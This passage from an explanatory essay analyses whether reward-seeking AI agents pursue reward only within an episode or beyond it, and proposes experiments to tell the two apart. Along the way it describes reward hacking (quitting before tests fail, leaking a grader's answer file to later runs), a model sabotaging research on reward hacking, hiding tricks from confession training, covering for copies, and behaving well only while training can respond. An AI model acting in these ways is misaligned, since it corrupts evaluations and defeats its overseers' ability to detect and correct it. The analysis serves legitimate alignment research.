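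The two sides partly agree. Those who stress reflexes accept that models flexibly pursue high scores in some evaluations. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does in certain situations, not as a fixed trait. They suggest that a model might follow simple rules for pleasing users in ordinary chat but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training. The two sides still disagree about how much everyday work resembles those tasks.

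It is hard to tell from everyday experience whether signs of grading themselves make a model cheat more, because graded exercises also tend to be longer than conversations, with nobody stepping in to correct the model. An experimenter could give a model the same programming job under four conditions, with or without a visible score and with or without regular comments from a person. Signs of grading would matter in their own right if the score made cheating more common even when a person was commenting, but not if cheating depended only on whether a person was there.

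Seeing a score could trigger cheating as a reflex, so even a strong effect of the score would not show that the model was pursuing it. The experimenter would also have to measure the grader gap under each condition, because a reflex would increase cheating without making the model more responsive to what it believed the grader preferred.

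## Whether any of this shows pursuit that stops at the end of the episode

Suppose the agent steering OpenAI's boat circled because it wanted reward. It could have wanted reward only in the race it was in, or in later races too. Watching it circle doesn't tell us which, unless circling in this race would reduce its reward in later ones.

In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) describes the narrower kind of agent, a "reward-on-the-episode seeker", which values high reward for its own sake but only in the current episode. An agent that wanted to maximise its reward over all time would not qualify. Carlsmith thinks people sometimes move too quickly from claiming that a model wants the reward training pushes it towards to claiming that it wants such reward for ever.

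The agent could instead be a beyond-episode reward-seeker, which also values reward in later episodes, either for later runs of itself or for copies running elsewhere.

### What training can and cannot limit

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The "intuitive episode" is a natural unit of the task, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The "incentivized episode" is the period after an action during which its consequences can affect how training changes the model. If training runs from January to the end of June, this period can't exceed six months, because nothing in July can affect an update made in June. It is usually much shorter. Carlsmith's definition of a reward-on-the-episode seeker uses the incentivized episode.

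The period researchers call an episode can differ from the period over which training shapes a model's behavior. Carlsmith notes that training encourages the usual kind of language model to do computation that also helps it predict later words. Researchers who treated each word prediction as a separate episode might wrongly conclude that the model never learns to prepare for those words.

Even the incentivized episode limits only what training responds to, so a model's goal can extend beyond it. In Carlsmith's example, developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. The model might learn the goal of getting coins only within those ten minutes, or of getting coins over all time. Training penalises the longer-term goal only when it leads the model to give up coins within the ten minutes.

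Several other limits are easy to confuse with the end of an episode:

| Limit | What happens to reward beyond it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A planner's horizon | The search never reaches it | Murphy's program looks at most 800 frames ahead |
| Discounting | It counts for less the later it comes | At 0.99 per step, reward 500 steps away counts for under 1 percent |
| End of a run | The run's return leaves it out | A coding model's attempt at one problem |
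| End of the incentivized episode | It cannot affect how training treats the action | Anything that happens after the last update |

Discounting can make the effective limit much shorter than the run, but it usually doesn't for language models. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) notes that when developers train them on tasks with checkable answers, reward usually comes only at the end and the discount factor is typically 1. The first word of an answer then gets as much credit for the final score as the last word.

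A language model also helps decide how long its episode lasts, since its answer ends when it produces an end marker. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes ThinkPrune, a method that gives zero reward to any answer over a certain length and lowers the limit during training. A model trained this way may stop early simply because long answers earned no reward in training, so its short answers aren't evidence of how far ahead it looks.

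An agent's concern could also stop well before the end of the episode. Redwood Research describes an agent that cares only about the return on its current action. If the episode has a single undiscounted reward at the end, this agent behaves like one that cares about the whole episode. Developers might create such an agent on purpose with a method such as *MONA* (2025), which trains each action only on its immediate reward, including an overseer's approval of where the action is likely to lead.

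### Which time limits each case rules out

An agent can pause a game indefinitely without looking indefinitely far ahead. Murphy's Tetris program searched at most about 13 seconds into the future, and the game stayed paused as long as each new search favoured staying paused for a few more frames. The pause does suggest that the search reached the landing of the next piece, since otherwise the program had no loss to avoid, but it doesn't show that the program gave weight to anything later.

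We can infer even less from loops. Suppose the robot in the corridor must either circle for all 40 steps or walk straight to the door. If it maximises discounted reward, it should circle when its discount factor is above about 0.956 or below about 0.1. In the second case, the next coin is worth more to it than the door, which is one step further away. Circling therefore rules out only the values in between. The boat could likewise loop because it looks only one target ahead or because it values every point in the race.

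The Road Runner agent gets the extra points after it has lost a life, so if it dies in order to get them, its pursuit extends beyond its current life. It need not extend beyond the current game.

A coding model that makes its program quit before the tests can fail gets its reward when the grader reports. If the model does this for the reward, it must care about what happens after it writes the line that stops the tests. So it can't care only about the next few words, though it may care about later episodes. When nothing the model does now affects later episodes, a reward-seeking model will maximise reward in the current episode whether or not it also cares about later ones.

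However, an agent can affect later episodes just by choosing how long this one lasts. Suppose the robot has 400 steps in total and a new episode starts as soon as the previous one ends. Finishing episodes sooner then leaves time for more of them.

| Charge per step | Plan | Return per episode | Total over 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Circle, then reach the door on step 40 | 29 | 290 |
| 0 | Walk straight to the door | 11 | 1,100 |
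| 4 | Step into the pit | −4 | −1,600 |
| 4 | Walk straight to the door | −5 | −500 |

An agent that seeks reward only within the current episode circles when there is no penalty and steps into the pit when the penalty is 4. An agent that adds up reward over all 400 steps walks to the door in both cases, so circling or stepping into the pit would be evidence against the agent seeking reward beyond the current episode. If the experimenters fixed the number of episodes instead of the number of steps, the two agents would behave alike again.

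The same reasoning applies to an endless pause, which prevents the next game from starting. But this reasoning holds only if the agent has information that another episode is coming. Murphy's program looked only a few seconds ahead, and OpenAI's account gives no reason to think the agent steering the boat had information about later races.

A language model might know that if developers notice its programs keep quitting early, they may repair the grader, and later runs will lose an easy source of reward. A model that seeks reward beyond the episode and expects this might avoid quitting so obviously. An obvious early exit is therefore slight evidence that the model seeks reward only within the episode, provided it had considered the consequences for later runs.

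### Offering more reward later

A better test makes the agent choose between reward now and a larger reward in a later episode. With the lever in the corridor, for example, the agent chooses between 5 points now and 20 more in the next episode.

A robot that leaves the lever alone isn't necessarily episode-bound, because it might value later episodes but discount them heavily. Suppose that it discounts at the same rate across both episodes, and that apart from pulling the lever it only circles:

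| Discount factor | Value of circling in both episodes | Value of pulling the lever first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 27.8 | 34.1 |
| 0.96 | 12.3 | 10.0 |

At 0.96 the robot does not pull the lever even though it counts reward in both episodes. The experimenters therefore need a second lever with the same penalty and delay, in an episode long enough for the extra points to arrive before it ends. If a robot pulls this lever but not the original one, it is responding to the boundary between episodes rather than to the delay.

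Experimenters should also vary whether the later reward goes to the same robot, a copy with the same weights, or a different robot, because an agent might care about its own next run but not about a copy running at the same time. They should introduce the levers only after training, or the robot might pull one from habit.

For language models, experimenters could adapt the method that Højmark and colleagues used to measure the grader gap. One copy of a model would read documents saying that notes left in a shared folder help later runs score well. Another copy would read documents saying that the folder is erased after every run. Writing a note would take time the model needed for its own task. The useful information would be something like the location of a grader's answer file, which would raise a later run's score without helping any user. If the first copy left many more such notes than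 the second, it would seem to value later reward.

The grader gap alone doesn't show whether the pursuit stops at the end of the episode, because either a wish for approval now or a wish to avoid being changed later could produce it.

Redwood Research discusses another test, in which developers honestly offer a model full control over its own training in an isolated environment. A model that cared only about the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it expected the developers to stop using it afterwards. A model that wanted influence later might decline, but so might any model that didn't believe the offer and expected the developers to interrupt and retrain it.

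### Playing against a past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested a simple version of the choice between present and later reward. They examined whether an algorithm designed to maximize only immediate reward would still learn to give some of it up for more later. They were concerned that systems such as news recommenders might improve their accuracy by changing their users instead of predicting them better.

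Their game is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. At each step, it cooperates or defects and receives one of these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent averages 0 if it cooperates every time and −0.5 if it defects every time. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so each update counted only the reward at the current step, which in effect made every step a separate episode.

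The agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, learned to defect. An agent that cooperated last time gets the benefit now whichever move it makes, so the benefit does not train it to cooperate again.

Adding population-based training often changed the result. This method trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The researchers ranked agents by their reward on the most recent step. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 on that step and one that always defects gets −0.5, so copying can spread cooperation even though each agent's own updates favour defecting. Larger populations and more frequent copying led to more cooperation.

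Processes other than copying can also do this. When Krueger and colleagues replaced copying with a second layer of REINFORCE that added up reward over a period, agents again learned to cooperate, but only if the period was longer than one step.

The Q-learning agents predicted only immediate reward and acted at random 10 percent of the time, yet they ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. This happened only when the researchers started the agent with an invented memory of a bad defection and set its previous move to "cooperate". Without these starting conditions, the agents always learned to defect.

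The cooperating agents had misleading estimates. When defecting looks better, an agent switches to it and gets −0.5 for each defection after the first. Its estimate for defecting then falls, and it goes back to cooperating. It never learns that defecting would earn 0.5 more than cooperating at any given moment, because it mostly defects after defecting and cooperates after cooperating.

Such a test can mislead anyone who uses it to identify an agent's aims. The Q-learning agent chooses moves by predicted immediate reward alone, yet it behaves as though it were investing in the future. It is even harder to attribute an aim to the REINFORCE agents, because each policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting, and the agent observes nothing. The experiment shows which behaviour training favours but doesn't establish what an agent wants. In Carlsmith's terms, adding population-based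 training can make the incentivized episode longer than the episode the researchers had in mind.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy, moving the agents between copies of the game so that when one agent cooperated, a different agent got the benefit. This reduced cooperation almost to its original level in most settings, though with 10 agents and copying after every step, the agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. In a simulated news service, population-based training made users' interests change faster and further, and moving the recommenders around did not solve the problem.

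Repeated retraining can have a similar effect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) discusses recommenders that choose each item separately but are designed to maximise a long-term measure, such as a user's activity over the next month. Each new version learns from what happened after the previous version's choices and improves on those choices. If the estimates of that measure are accurate enough, repeated retraining can produce the policy that long-term reinforcement learning would have found. A developer who examined only one round of training would underestimate how far ahead the system had come to optimise.

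### Which aim training is likelier to produce

In 2026, researchers debated whether a language model that pursued reward would care about reward only on the current episode or beyond it.

Those who expect an agent to pursue reward only within the episode argue that training penalises pursuing it beyond the episode whenever episodes affect each other. For example, some developers train a model to confess to any cheating in a task it has just done. Redwood Research counts the confession as a separate episode because it gets its own reward. Suppose an honest confession earns 1 point, while hiding a trick earns nothing now but keeps the trick available for 20 later tasks. A beyond-episode reward-seeker has a reason to hide the trick, but training will make hiding less likely because it forgoes the point that an episode-bound reward-seeker gets by confessing.

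A model checking another copy's work faces a similar choice. Redwood Research expects an episode-bound reward-seeker to report the copy's misbehaviour, because it gains nothing by covering for the copy. Supporters of this view also point out that thinking about later episodes takes effort without adding reward in the current one.

However, training penalises an aim that extends beyond the episode only if the model gets chances to pursue it by giving up reward within the episode. When developers keep episodes separate, that aim earns the same reward as one limited to the episode. Carlsmith adds that goals may not have time limits by default. A model given five minutes to solve a mathematical problem may still have the goal of getting it solved after the time runs out. But he also notes that training would penalise the model if it spent those minutes writing to the world to ask for a solution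 within a century.

A beyond-episode reward-seeker might also hide its aim. If it understood that training would change it for covering up a trick, it could confess during training and start covering up later. It would also pass the lever test by leaving the lever alone whenever it thought training could respond. Carlsmith doubts that this strategy would reliably protect a model's goals, because training might keep changing them anyway. The strategy might be especially hard for a model that wants reward in all episodes, since in nearly every episode it would be tempted to increase reward in the others. It might also be easier for training to narrow the scope of the reward the model wants than to teach the model to hide a wider aim.

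Whose reward a model would pursue depends partly on what it treats as itself. Text about AI usually refers to all copies of a model by a single name, as if they were one thing, which could lead the model to pursue reward for every copy. *The Artificial Self* describes AI identity as unsettled and shaped in different ways by the demands of useful work, the convenience of users and developers, and selection for systems that persist.

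Alex Meinke of Apollo Research, who helped measure the grader gap, argues that current training often encourages a model to identify with its copies. A model may send parts of a task to copies of itself. On a long task, it may also have to continue from a summary once the full record is too long for it to read, so one run depends on what an earlier one left behind. Meinke thinks this kind of training is currently much more common than training that sets copies against each other.

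*General learned delegation by clones* (2026) describes a clear example, in which a main agent learns to create copies with the same weights, give them parts of a problem and combine their answers. One reward for the whole task trains all of them. If one copy helps another and the final answer improves, training can strengthen that choice.

But a model can care about the other copies of itself working on the same problem without caring about reward beyond the episode. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so by that definition all those copies are in the same episode. The model could learn to care about whoever shares its reward or about every copy of itself, since training on shared tasks rewards both equally.

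How developers divide the reward therefore matters more than whether copies work together. Suppose a model loses 1 point by helping another copy, which gains 3. Training favours helping if the two share their points, because the total rises by 2, but discourages it if each copy is scored separately, because the helper only loses. People who expect the narrower aim predict that models will increasingly work on the same software project while developers score each one's part separately.

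As evidence that models already care about later reward, Meinke cites a study of reward hacking by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. A model that had learned to hack tried to sabotage research on preventing reward hacking, and Meinke interprets this as an attempt to make reward easier to get for future instances of the model. The sabotage would not have raised the model's reward on its current task, so concern for the current episode doesn't explain it well. But learning to hack can also lead to misbehaviour elsewhere, so the model may have tried to sabotage the research for a reason unrelated to future reward.

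An experimenter could test Meinke's suggestion by training a model to work with copies of itself under a shared reward, then giving it a request for help from a copy on an unrelated task. The two would now have separate scores, and helping would raise the copy's score by more than it lowered the model's. A comparison model, trained on the same tasks without copies, would show how often a model helps without that training. If the model trained with copies helped more often than the comparison model, and helped its own copies more than it helped other models, the training had probably led it to value its copies' rewards as well as its own. If it helped only when the score was shared, it had learned to cooperate within an episode.
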